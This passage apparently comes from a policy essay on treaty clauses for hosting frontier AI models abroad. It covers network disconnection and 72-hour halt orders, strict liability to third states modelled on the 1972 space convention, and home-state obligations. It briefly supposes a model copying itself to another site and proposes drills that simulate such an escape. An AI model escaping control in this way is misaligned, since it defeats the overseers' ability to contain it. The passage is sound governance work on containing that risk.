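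Disconnecting the network first would usually contain the model without destroying evidence in the machines' memory. Disconnection would not help if the model had already copied itself elsewhere, and H could not enforce the order at a site in another country. A host could also abuse the power, for example by inventing a danger during a trade dispute. The 72-hour limit keeps that threat small, and the agreement could require a state to pay for the idle chips if it orders a halt in bad faith.

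The compensation clause has to give C rights of its own. Under treaty law, two states can grant a right to a third state such as C if it accepts, but they cannot take away claims the third state already has.

> If a model at the site causes damage in another state, that state may claim full compensation from either the guest state or the host state before the tribunal established by this agreement. The claiming state need not prove fault. The guest state shall reimburse the host state, except for damage caused by the host state's own failures. The developer shall reimburse the guest state and carry insurance at the level set in the annex.

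C would no longer have to decide which government was lying about who could have stopped the model. It would collect from one, and the two governments could then divide the cost between themselves. The 1972 space convention uses a similar rule when several states take part in a launch. The International Law Commission's later principles on cross-border losses also favour holding the operator liable even without fault, backed by insurance. The Commission says the principles leave any claim based on state responsibility intact.

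If the guest is G, the operator's home state, A, must sign too. Otherwise A could order its company to ignore a halt or withhold the logs without breaking any promise to H or G. The agreement could provide that no licence takes effect until the operator's home state has promised not to obstruct it.

These clauses meet most of the legal objections, but some of the parties may reject them. A developer would have to admit two sets of inspectors, even if it wanted an enclave to keep officials out. The host, seeking rent and investment, would become liable for a model it did not build and would probably demand a cap on that liability. Insurers might not cover a frontier developer for losses on the scale that governments fear. A and H may also feel little pressure to offer C generous terms, because C will not take part in their negotiations.

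Both states would also need staff to carry out the clauses. H would have to employ specialists who could judge a halt order at any hour, and A would have to keep inspectors abroad even if nothing went wrong for years. The two states could test these arrangements before granting the first licence by simulating an escape, cutting the network connection and timing how long it took to warn a third government.
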